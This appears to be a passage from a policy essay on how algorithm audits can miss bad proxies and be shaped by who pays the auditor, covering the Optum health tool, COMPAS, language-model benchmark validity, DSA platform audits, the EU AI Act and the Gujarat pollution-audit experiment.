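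The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data for 3,695,943 patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Together, the researchers and the manufacturer changed only the model's target, to one that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84% to 7,758. This was a trial on the manufacturer's data, and the improved version was still planned for a future release when the paper was published.

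The manufacturer, Optum, thanked the researchers but called their conclusion "misleading" in a statement that the AI Incident Database reproduces. It said its cost model was only one of many pieces of information meant to guide enrolment, and that the most important was the doctor's expertise. The hospital's records allow a partial check of that defence. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Randomly picking as many patients from each score band as had enrolled from it would have given 18.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Picking those with the worst predicted health in each band would have given 26.9%. The doctors at this hospital therefore corrected very little of the bias.

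### The audits it would have passed

An auditor who inspected the tool's inputs would have found nothing wrong, because its developers had excluded race. The tool would also have passed a check of its accuracy. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated ten of the most widely used tools, including this one, by how well they predicted cost.

A more careful auditor might have tested calibration, that is, whether a given score corresponds to the same outcome in every group. The scores were roughly calibrated for cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995.

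New York's impact ratio would have indicated bias in the wrong direction. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those the tool identified automatically, so it selected them at about 1.6 times the white rate. White patients would have had the low ratio, about 0.63, and an auditor who relied on this measure might have concluded that the tool favoured Black patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues exposed the problem by testing calibration against health instead of cost. An auditor whose remit fixes the outcome as cost can't run that test, however skilled or independent.

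There are reasons to target cost, since the programmes exist partly to save money and the patients with the highest future costs might benefit most. But the tool's stated goal was to find people with complex health needs, and Obermeyer and colleagues point to evidence that the programmes mostly prevent acute crises and do not reduce costs overall. If a hospital had said openly that it wanted to find its most expensive patients, cost would have been a valid measure, and critics would have had to object to the purpose rather than the measure.

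### Two correct findings about COMPAS

Even when everyone agrees on the outcome, an auditor has to decide what equal treatment means. COMPAS, a tool made by Northpointe, scores criminal defendants from one to ten on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined its scores in Broward County, Florida, and found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled high-risk. Northpointe replied that the label meant the same thing for both groups, because about the same share of high-risk Black and white defendants did reoffend.

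Both findings were correct. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why, using the same county's data. For any group of defendants and any cut-off for "high risk",

FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR)

where

- p is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled high-risk who reoffend
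- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels low-risk
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool labels high-risk.

The formula follows from counting people. In a group of N, the tool correctly labels N × p × (1 − FNR) reoffenders as high-risk. Multiplying that by (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV gives the number of non-reoffenders it labels high-risk, and dividing that by the total number of non-reoffenders, N × (1 − p), gives the false positive rate.

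Northpointe's criterion, predictive parity, requires equal PPVs across groups. ProPublica's, error rate balance, requires equal FPRs and equal FNRs across groups. Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.60 and an FNR of 0.35 in each of two groups of 3,000 people, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.4.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 1,500 | 1,200 |
| Reoffend and have a high-risk label | 975 | 780 |
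| Do not reoffend | 1,500 | 1,800 |
| Do not reoffend but have a high-risk label | 650 | 520 |
| PPV | 975 ÷ 1,625 = 0.60 | 780 ÷ 1,300 = 0.60 |
| FNR | 525 ÷ 1,500 = 0.35 | 420 ÷ 1,200 = 0.35 |
| FPR | 650 ÷ 1,500 ≈ 0.43 | 520 ÷ 1,800 ≈ 0.29 |

An innocent member of group A is about one and a half times as likely to get a high-risk label as an innocent member of group B, although nobody has intentionally treated the groups differently. Only a tool whose high-risk labels were never wrong could avoid the conflict. In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so COMPAS could not satisfy predictive parity without some imbalance in its errors.

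A developer can choose which measure differs between the groups. Lowering group A's false positive rate to 0.29 while keeping its PPV at 0.60 would make the tool miss 850 of the 1,500 reoffenders instead of 525. For COMPAS, Chouldechova calculated that the same adjustment would raise the false negative rate for Black defendants to about 0.7. The developer could instead give up predictive parity, for instance by setting a different cut-off for each group, but a high-risk label would then no longer indicate the same chance of reoffending in each group.

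Statistics can measure the harm each option causes, but they can't settle which harm is worse. Jacobs and Wallach argue that the two camps held different theories of fairness. One camp wanted a score to have the same meaning for everyone, and the other wanted the burden of mistakes to fall equally. Jacobs and Wallach call this a debate about values, and object that presenting it as mathematics shuts out the people the scores affect. An auditor probably can't avoid taking a side, since using only one of the criteria in a report already means choosing one theory over the other.

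Both camps also used the same proxy for reoffending. COMPAS defines it as a new arrest within two years, but many offenders are never caught. According to FBI figures that Chouldechova cites, police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Suppose that 60% of each group in the example reoffended, but police arrested five-sixths of the offenders in group A and two-thirds of those in group B. The recorded base rates would be 0.5 and 0.4, as in the table, and neither criterion would reveal that the groups had reoffended at the same rate.

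### Choosing the metric after seeing the results

When several criteria are defensible, someone can compute all of them and publish only the most flattering result. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes two versions of this selective reporting. In one, the analyst picks one metric but reports it only for groups that show no gap. The paper likens this to p-hacking, in which a researcher runs many statistical tests and publishes only the favorable results. In the other, the analyst tries different metrics until the system passes one.

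ICLR Blogposts' *Fairness Audits as Theater* argues that commissioned auditors have a reason to choose metrics and groups that favor the client, because they answer to the client. That is plausible, but the essay documents no hired auditor who did it. The COMPAS case suggests that an auditor could do it without lying. One working for Northpointe could have accurately reported predictive parity and left out the error rates. Lam and colleagues' public list of criteria would prevent this by fixing the metrics and groups in advance, though whoever writes the list still chooses between the theories of fairness.

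### Tests of language models

Auditors of chatbots and other language models often rely on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) says that benchmark scores influence procurement guidelines and evaluations before release, yet researchers rarely examine what the scores measure. Recent work that does examine this gives reason for concern.

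Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Only 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Reviewers agreed only moderately on the papers that two of them coded, and the review stopped at 2024 and left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found similar problems in safety benchmarks. Only 38% tied their definitions or proxies to an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard, and 68% tested single exchanges, although people usually have longer conversations with these systems.

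*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) examines benchmark scores, since missing documentation does not prove that a test is bad. It compares the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Two bias benchmarks should rank the models similarly, and their rankings should resemble each other more than they resemble the ranking on a reasoning test. These are the convergent and discriminant tests from Jacobs and Wallach's list. Safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly. Some may be invalid, or they may capture different parts of a broad concept.

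BBQ is a set of questions designed to reveal social stereotypes. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings by BBQ accuracy resembled rankings on reasoning tests more closely than rankings on other bias tests. They also found that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a commercial model. An auditor could confirm that a company had run the test properly and reported the right number, and a buyer would still have learned more about the model's reasoning than about its bias. The problem may be common. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general ability.

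*Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) compares ten bias tests run on the same ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4. Eight of the tests detected gender bias about occupations. BBQ and one other, which use direct questions, detected almost none because the models had learned to answer such questions neutrally. The eight tests agreed no better than chance on which models were more biased, scoring 0.07 on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. They also disagreed on the direction of the bias. Models tended to favour women when they had to choose between two equally qualified candidates, but tended to follow the usual stereotypes in free writing.

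The ten models might have been too similar to rank, so Guey and colleagues added six weaker ones. Several tests then each gave more consistent results, but they still did not agree with each other. Most likely, the tests measure different things. Each test had only 12 to 40 questions, and the study was too small to rule out weak agreement. Even so, the result undermines any policy of buying the model with the best bias score, because another reputable test might well reverse the order.

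### Making validity a criterion

A regulator could respond by writing a validity test into the audit. For the health tool, the rule might require that Black and white patients with the same score have the same average number of chronic conditions, within a stated margin. An ordinary compliance auditor could check that, and the tool would have failed. Ragnedda and Ruiu suggest a more general requirement that every audit of a consequential system name the proxies and explain why they represent the underlying goal. For language models, Bean and colleagues offer a checklist that an auditor could adopt. Its requirements include a precise definition of what the benchmark measures, a representative sample of tasks, estimates of uncertainty and a justification of the benchmark's validity.

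This reply weakens any claim that compliance audits are inherently unable to detect bad targets. The usual checks missed the flaw in the health tool only because they used cost as the outcome. If they had used health instead, simple calculations would have revealed it.

The new criterion would also rely on a proxy. A count of chronic conditions depends on diagnoses, and people who rarely see a doctor have fewer of them. The count may therefore understate illness in the same patients whose low spending skewed the original tool's results. Blood tests help, but only for patients who get them. The hospital's actual goal is to find the patients who would benefit from extra care, and they are not necessarily the sickest. A duty to explain the proxy is more flexible than a fixed number, but a company can satisfy it with a weak explanation unless the auditor has the authority to reject one.

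Other disagreements are about what the construct means. In the position paper *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) separate conceptual debates, about what a term such as "fairness" should cover, from operational debates, about whether a particular test measures it. They want people with different perspectives to take part in the conceptual debates. An auditor can do much to settle whether a test measures error rates accurately. Whether a court should care more about error rates or predictive parity is a conceptual question, and anyone applying a validity criterion must first assume an answer to it.

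A rule-maker also has to know which proxies are unreliable. Before 2019, companies, non-profit hospitals, government agencies and academics all used cost to find patients who needed extra care, and the actuaries graded the tools on how well they predicted it. A validity rule based on the expert consensus of the time might well have required tools to predict cost accurately.

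## Do broader audit standards close the gap?

Rule-makers who cannot tell which proxy is reliable might regulate how auditors work rather than specify metrics. They have tried this with standards for testing technical systems, audits of how companies manage risk, and certificates for companies' internal procedures.

### A standard for DNA-matching software

Samples from crime scenes often contain DNA from several people. US forensic laboratories increasingly analyse such mixtures with probabilistic genotyping software. The software calculates a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the DNA evidence is if the suspect contributed to the sample than if an unknown person did. A ratio well above 1 is evidence that the suspect contributed, and a ratio below 1 is evidence against it. The makers of STRmix, one of the two leading programs, say that laboratories had used it in more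 than 690,000 criminal cases by March 2025.

A laboratory has to test such a program on samples from known contributors before using it in casework. ASB 018, a standard published in 2020 by the American Academy of Forensic Sciences' standards board, lists what these tests must cover. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) treats the tests as audits. Courts rely on them. Federal judges have excluded results for samples outside the range the laboratory had tested, and in *United States v. Anderson* the court counted compliance with the standard in favour of admitting the evidence.

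Jin and colleagues checked five published test reports on STRmix, from four laboratories, against the standard. They chose the most permissive reading wherever the wording was unclear, and found that all five reports complied. Only one report, from the Maryland State Police, includes a claim of compliance, and three are older than the standard. The study therefore shows what the wording allows, but not whether laboratories set out to exploit it. It also suggests that these laboratories could have adopted the standard without changing much. The sample is small, since 91 US laboratories use STRmix. Two of the five researchers regularly testify as expert witnesses in cases that involve such software.

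Before running the program, the analyst has to estimate how many people contributed to the sample, and the estimate is often wrong. In one of New York City's two reports, analysts underestimated the number in 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, and the program then missed several true contributors. A realistic test would therefore use the analysts' own estimates, but the laboratories in Maryland and Palm Beach gave the program the true number, so their tests left out this source of error.

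Both still complied, because the standard requires laboratories to "address" accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and precision and, separately, to "consider" the effect of overestimating or underestimating the number of contributors. A laboratory can meet both requirements by measuring the error rate with the correct number of contributors, then changing the number and noting whether the likelihood ratio rises or falls. This doesn't show how often a wrong estimate of the number leads to a wrong answer.

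According to the factsheet that accompanies the standard, these tests should establish the range of DNA profiles on which a laboratory can use the program effectively. The other gap is that the standard does not require the laboratory to write that range down, or to decide beforehand what error rate it would accept. In Maryland's tests, up to 1.3% of the results for non-contributors wrongly suggested that they had contributed, and up to 16% of the results for true contributors wrongly suggested that they had not. The laboratory concluded that the program had performed "as expected". None of the five reports ruled out using the program on any type of sample because of the errors it described.

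Maryland had set no performance threshold, so it could hardly have failed the conformity question on performance. The standard's drafters evidently also wanted an answer to the validity question, whether results on test samples indicate reliability in real cases, but they addressed much of it in the definitions and the factsheet. The board's standard leaves each laboratory to set the performance criterion or omit it. The standard does not cover whether courts should use such software at all.

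Jin and colleagues propose that standards name who must do each task, replace words such as "consider" with minimum activities, and require the preliminary steps that later ones depend on. Naming the responsible party matters because the developer of STRmix appears to have done some of the testing itself. According to the memo that opens the Colorado laboratory's report, the developer submitted the summary and the data files. Jin and colleagues also want people from outside the laboratories, such as defence lawyers, to help draft the standards, because laboratories prefer flexibility.

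Better wording could close much of this gap without a national error threshold. A laboratory might have to announce before testing the highest error rate it will accept, such as one false positive in 1,000 comparisons, and commit not to use the program on any type of mixture that exceeds that rate. It could still choose a lax limit, but a defence lawyer could then challenge a specific number. It helps that the laboratory knows whose DNA is in its test samples, so everyone can agree on which answers are wrong.

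### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

There is no known correct answer for how much a recommender system harms teenagers or distorts an election. The EU's Digital Services Act nevertheless requires the largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess such risks every year. The European Commission, which enforces these duties, added ChatGPT to the list of covered search engines in August 2026 (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026), so audits under the Act will soon extend to a chatbot.

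Under Article 34 of the Act, a platform must identify the "systemic risks" that its service creates, including risks to fundamental rights, public health, minors and elections. It must also do this before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Article 35 requires the platform to reduce the risks. Under Article 37, an independent firm that the platform chooses and pays must audit its compliance each year with these duties and the Act's others, which range from handling complaints to labelling adverts. For each obligation, the auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative, and recommends improvements unless the opinion is fully positive. The platform must publish the report.

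Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, called this regime a "particularly powerful analogy" when they argued for outside assessment of AI models. The mandate is broad on paper. A delegated regulation that sets the detailed audit rules requires auditors to analyse whether a platform has assessed its risks diligently and whether its countermeasures are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". An auditor can't judge effectiveness without asking whether the platform's safety metrics track real harm, so the mandate includes the validity question.

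In practice, the platforms have supplied many of the audit criteria. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) found that EY, the accounting firm that audited Facebook, usually used the text of the law as its criterion and added "management's definition" of vague terms. EY's contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, excluded opinions on legal interpretation. For example, Article 23 of the DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content. Facebook's threshold starts at seven infringements in a year, which trigger a 24-hour block. Under this approach, the auditor checks whether Facebook applies its threshold but doesn't assess whether the threshold is too high.

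The delegated regulation is partly responsible, since it requires auditors to define their criteria using information that includes the platform's own benchmarks. Holznagel thinks this provision can apply only to the choice of metrics, because otherwise the auditor would assess compliance with the platform's reading of the law. He accepts that auditors who interpret the law themselves would sometimes disagree, but thinks this is useful while the meaning of the duties is unsettled. Lam and colleagues instead argue for fixed public criteria, but the platforms' definitions don't meet that standard either, since each platform can write its own.

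*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect by comparing four first-round reports on the same rules. The Act bans adverts based on profiling for users whom the platform knows "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. Facebook and Instagram's auditors took this to mean the user's stated age, so a 14-year-old who claims to be 20 counts as an adult. YouTube's auditors wrote that they had confirmed "with reasonable accuracy" that the platform sorted minors from adults, but published no method or error rate. Both companies received positive conclusions.

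TikTok's auditor, KPMG, was more candid about a different rule, saying it could not establish whether users' choices had properly altered their recommendations throughout the audit period. TikTok received a negative conclusion. In these reports, a client fared worse when its auditor admitted a limit than when its auditor made an unsupported claim. Solarova and colleagues saw only the public versions, and the confidential annexes may contain better evidence. They suggest that auditors use simulated accounts, much like the housing testers, to compare what the platform shows to apparent teenagers and apparent adults.

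### What the published rounds found

Most overall opinions have been negative, including 19 of 23 in the second round, largely because one failed obligation is normally enough to make the overall opinion negative. Opinions on single obligations are more favourable. According to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), the negative share fell from 11% in the first round to 6% in the second, while the positive share rose from 72% to 79%. KPMG is itself one of the auditors. Its totals are less informative than its breakdown by article, and they seem to leave out obligations on which auditors reached no conclusion, since the other three categories add up to 100%.

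| Obligation, second round | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess systemic risks, Article 34(1) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Keep the supporting documents, Article 34(3) | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Reduce the risks, Article 35(1) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Tell people promptly what happened to content they reported, Article 16(5) | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |

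Auditors were harshest about the duty to send prompt notices, where a late or missing message is easy to identify. On open-ended duties, they mostly added comments. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement* (Albert, 2025) reviews all 19 first-round reports and finds these comments generally vague and procedural. At least three auditors recommended a clearer policy on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment. They did not say that any particular feature should have had one, a judgment that would have required deciding what counts as a critical impact.

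Many of the missing conclusions stem from the advice of an audit industry group that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. It advised auditors that in many cases they should not judge an obligation while the Commission is investigating it, because the Commission may hold evidence they have not seen. Albert suspects that fear of liability also plays a part, and Holznagel finds no legal basis for the practice. EY followed it in the first round and gave no conclusion on whether Facebook had properly assessed or reduced its systemic risks. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) provisionally found that Meta had done neither for scam adverts, and that the risk had stayed largely unchanged across its first four yearly assessments. Meta can still contest these findings.

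FTI Consulting, which audited X in the first round, ignored the industry's advice and gave negative opinions on duties that the Commission was already investigating. X's policy was to leave some borderline posts up but show them to fewer people. X treated this policy purely as a safeguard, but FTI objected that leaving the posts up could also create risk. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations and hired another firm, BDO. BDO belongs to the industry group and withheld its conclusions wherever an investigation was open.

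FTI has been just as firm with another client. Pornhub argued that checking every visitor's age would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that FTI rejected this argument and rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. KPMG also records a negative opinion in the second round on one platform's infinite scrolling and time-limited offers. The law clearly permits auditors to make substantive judgements, although few do.

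An outside benchmark seems to help. The Commission published guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025, and Scott and Jahangir report that most platforms now compare their own practices with them. Auditors can use the same guidelines, so on this subject a regulator sets much of the criterion that platforms used to set themselves.

Even a demanding auditor rarely questions a system's purpose. The Act requires a platform to consider how its recommender system contributes to risk, but not to justify building a system that maximises the time people spend on it. The objection to infinite scrolling comes close to questioning that purpose. The Commission has gone further in its preliminary findings against TikTok, Facebook and Instagram, which *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026) describes as a challenge to design choices central to the platforms' business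 models.

### Why accountants' methods prevailed

Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) anticipated much of this in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, before the first reports appeared. They studied the Act, its audit rules, the UK's Online Safety Act, companies' consultation responses and the services audit firms advertised. They warned that traditional auditors would impose their own standard methods, and that researchers' more ambitious techniques would get lost among subcontracts, broad portfolios of services and tight deadlines. EY, Deloitte and KPMG then carried out 17 of the first 19 audits.

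The firms brought ISAE 3000, a general assurance standard from accountancy. Auditors who follow it inspect records, question managers, watch staff at work and repeat some procedures, mainly to confirm that a company's controls exist and work. This approach suits an approval process, which will probably run the same way next month. Solarova and colleagues object that a recommender system keeps changing as it learns from new data, so a check on one day is weak evidence of how it behaves during the rest of the year.

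Terzis and colleagues also argue that once a law makes particular firms responsible for audits, the authority to settle what its vague terms mean moves from politics and research to those firms. In the Facebook audit, however, EY declined to interpret the law and left the definitions to Meta, so the wider legal duty gave the company more terms to define.

It is unclear whether the platforms' risk assessments have improved. KPMG found more mature procedures in the second round. Liberties, a European civil liberties group, compared the first two sets of risk reports on elections and public debate and found no meaningful progress in how platforms described or addressed the threats. Both may be right, since a platform can document its process better without learning anything new about its effects.

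### Certificates for procedures

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, applies to an organisation's "AI management system", the policies, roles and routines that govern how it develops or uses AI. The organisation decides which of its activities the system covers and sets its own AI policy and objectives. It must then assess risks, consider the consequences of its AI for individuals, groups and society, audit itself and correct failures. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation may omit some if it explains why in writing.

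Suppose the vendor of the letting software applies for a certificate. The auditor checks that the vendor has a procedure for assessing effects on tenants, that staff followed it, and that managers reviewed the results. If the assessment mentions that eviction filings are a poor proxy for unpaid rent, the auditor can ask what the vendor did about it. If nobody at the vendor noticed this problem, the records may still be in order. The certificate doesn't cover the product itself or confirm that its scores are accurate or fair.

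ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets rules for the firms that issue these certificates, including what their auditors must know about AI and how to calculate the time an audit needs. These rules should make careless certification less common, but they do not change what the certificate means. Both standards deal with the conformity question. The standards bodies write the procedural criteria, while the organisation sets its own objectives and measures itself against them.

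Such certificates have some value. A test of one version of a model becomes outdated with the next version, whereas a company with a working procedure might notice new problems as they arise. A buyer may also learn more from a certificate than from an impact ratio about whether a vendor will investigate complaints, but needs other evidence to judge whether a particular tool works.

### Conformity under the EU AI Act

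The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes requirements on particular "high-risk" AI systems, including tools for hiring, credit scoring and deciding who gets public benefits. The provider must complete a conformity assessment before selling such a system. This covers risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security. Terzis and colleagues note that only some applications require assessment by a "notified body", an outside organisation that a member state has approved for this work. The high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them.

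| Type of high-risk system | Who assesses conformity | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit, public benefits and most other listed uses | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems | The provider, if it fully applies recognised European standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products such as medical devices | Whoever assesses the product under its own safety law, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

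A provider that assesses itself checks its quality management system against the Act, examines its own technical documentation, and confirms that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation. It then signs a declaration and applies the CE mark. Regulators can inspect the documents later, but nobody outside the company has to read them before the system goes on sale.

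Some of the Act's requirements are broader than those of a typical compliance audit. Article 10 requires providers to state their assumptions about what their data "are supposed to measure and represent". The developer of the US health tool would have had to write down its assumption that medical spending represents medical need, and a sceptical reader might have spotted the problem. The Act therefore brings validity into the assessment, but for most high-risk systems the provider that chose the proxy is also the first to judge whether it is valid.

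Several parties write the criteria. Legislators set general requirements, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy. European standards bodies turn these into technical standards, and the law presumes that a provider who follows a recognised standard meets the requirements that standard covers. The provider defines the system's intended purpose and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Legislators ruled out some purposes by banning a short list of practices in the Act, including some kinds of social scoring. For everything else, an assessor takes the intended purpose as given.

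The Act's fundamental-rights impact assessment covers the system in use. Public bodies and private companies that provide public services must complete one before they first use most kinds of high-risk system. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it will affect and how it could harm them, how people will oversee it, and what will happen if things go wrong, including how people can complain. Banks that score borrowers and insurers that price life or health cover have the same duty, but most private employers that use hiring software do not. The duty is subject to the same postponement as the other high-risk rules.

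This assessment can reveal harms that no test of the software would show, such as an appeals process that applicants can't use in practice. But the organisation that wants to use the system writes the assessment itself, no independent auditor has to review it, and the organisation must notify the regulator of the results but need not wait for approval. The Act does not state what level of harm should stop a project. A city housing office assessing a tool for allocating housing assistance could decide that it should not rank applicants at all and cancel the purchase, but another office could complete the same form and go ahead without ever considering whether to rank them.

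## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

The Digital Services Act requires auditors to be independent but lets platforms choose and pay them, so it protects some parts of independence and not others. X replaced FTI Consulting after the firm issued negative opinions. X may have had other reasons, but any firm that audits a platform knows it could lose the client after a negative opinion.

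A company that chooses its own auditor can look for a lenient one and drop a strict one. If it also pays the auditor, it can set the fee too low to cover proper work, or withhold it until the findings arrive. The contract also sets the audit's scope. EY's contract with Meta excluded opinions on legal interpretation, a limit that would apply even to an auditor with no wish to please the client.

Whoever controls an audit's publication decides what outsiders learn from it. In The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?*, Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the auditing company Parity, describes turning down audits because companies demanded to review them before release. Heavy reliance on one client, shares in the audited company and the prospect of a job there can also affect an auditor's independence, according to Koivula and Tlaie (2025) in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments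 of General-Purpose AI*. Their main cautionary example is Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether these arrangements change what auditors report comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to commission a yearly audit. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and air emissions, and reports to the plant and the state regulator.

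The scheme's rules included safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could disqualify any that filed false reports. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. But the plants chose and paid their auditors, and often paid less than the measurements would have cost. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, whereas a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000 rupees.

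Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly moved about half of them to the new system for two years. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
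- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

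Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also backchecked plants under the old system. The legal limit for particulate matter from boilers was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met this limit and that 73% were between 75% and 100% of it. In the backchecks, only 19% of plants were in that range and 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

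The new system cut these false reports by 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the fund paid them. This is strong evidence that the incentives, rather than a shortage of skilled or honest people, produced the false readings. But some false reporting continued. Under the new system, auditors put 39% of their particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks.

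Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that difference, and capping the highest 1% of readings roughly halves it. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

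Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from a truthful report. The regulator rarely threatened to close a plant or ordered its power cut off when it was only slightly over a limit, but did so in over 70% of cases when readings were more than ten times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other. They estimate that doing the work properly would have cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per plant, and without backchecks the auditor could have taken the higher fee and skipped the sampling. Even with backchecks, auditors who wanted repeat business would have benefited from a reputation for leniency if assignment had not been random. The pollution that auditors reported jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which is some separate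 evidence for the bonus, but that comparison was not randomised.

### Factory inspectors

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) supports the same conclusion with data on factory inspectors. It analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at nearly 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries. One large auditing firm conducted all of them, checking each factory against a code of conduct imposed by its buyer. The inspectors recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit. They recorded about 8% fewer when the factory or its agent paid for the audit than when the buyer did, and 4% fewer when the team included someone who had inspected the factory before.

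Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory at different times, so permanent differences between factories can't explain the results. But nobody assigned the payer at random, and a factory might choose to pay for an audit when it is well prepared. Nobody repeated the inspections either, so a shorter list of violations could mean that inspectors missed some or that there were fewer to find. The study supports the Gujarat result but is too weak to establish it alone.

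### What carries over to AI

In AI auditing, auditees usually choose their own auditors and can switch to a cheaper or more lenient one. Duflo and colleagues blame the same arrangement for the false readings. They believe auditors have poor incentives to tell the truth in every market that works this way, although they warn that their results may not apply to other sectors.

A second team can recalculate an impact ratio, just as it can repeat a pollution reading. New York could pay someone to recalculate a fifth of the published ratios from employers' records. The State Comptroller's staff did something similar when they repeated the city's review of published audits and found far more potential violations than the city had.

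However, a backcheck only works if there is a right answer to compare with. Two auditors can honestly disagree about whether a platform's protection of teenagers is "reasonable", and a bonus for agreement would then reward them for guessing what their colleagues would write.

Random assignment also requires a pool of roughly interchangeable auditors. The Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year, all measuring the same pollutants by standard procedures. Chowdhury told The Markup that only 10 to 20 reputable firms offered algorithmic reviews. The market has grown since then. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in Britain's AI assurance market, but third-party providers are a fairly small part of it. Three accounting firms dominated the first audits under the Digital Services Act, so a random draw there would mostly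 move platforms between firms with similar methods.

Truthful reports reduced pollution in Gujarat because the plants had reason to fear the regulator, which had cut off utilities to about 10% of them in the year before the experiment. An AI company that faces no such regulator could receive an equally truthful report and change nothing.

### HireVue and pymetrics

The evidence on AI auditors themselves consists mostly of individual cases. Two of the best documented are audits of hiring software from 2020.

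HireVue sells software that scores job applicants on recorded video interviews and games. It hired O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a consultancy led by Cathy O'Neil, who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers one use of the software, a set of ready-made tests for graduates and other early-career applicants. The software scored each applicant in eight areas, such as adaptability, and ranked them. Employers interviewed those at the top, rejected those at the bottom and had a person review the rest.

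ORCAA began by asking HireVue's staff, a client, a researcher and organisations representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates how the tool could fail and what that would mean for them. This was a broad inquiry for a hired auditor, and it led ORCAA to discover that ethnic groups differed in how often HireVue's software set their videos aside for a human reviewer. The software did this with about 5% of videos because they contained too little to score. A main cause was very short answers, such as "I don't know", which minority candidates gave more often. HireVue started scoring these answers automatically, which closed the gap in review rates. ORCAA did not report whether the candidates fared better as a result.

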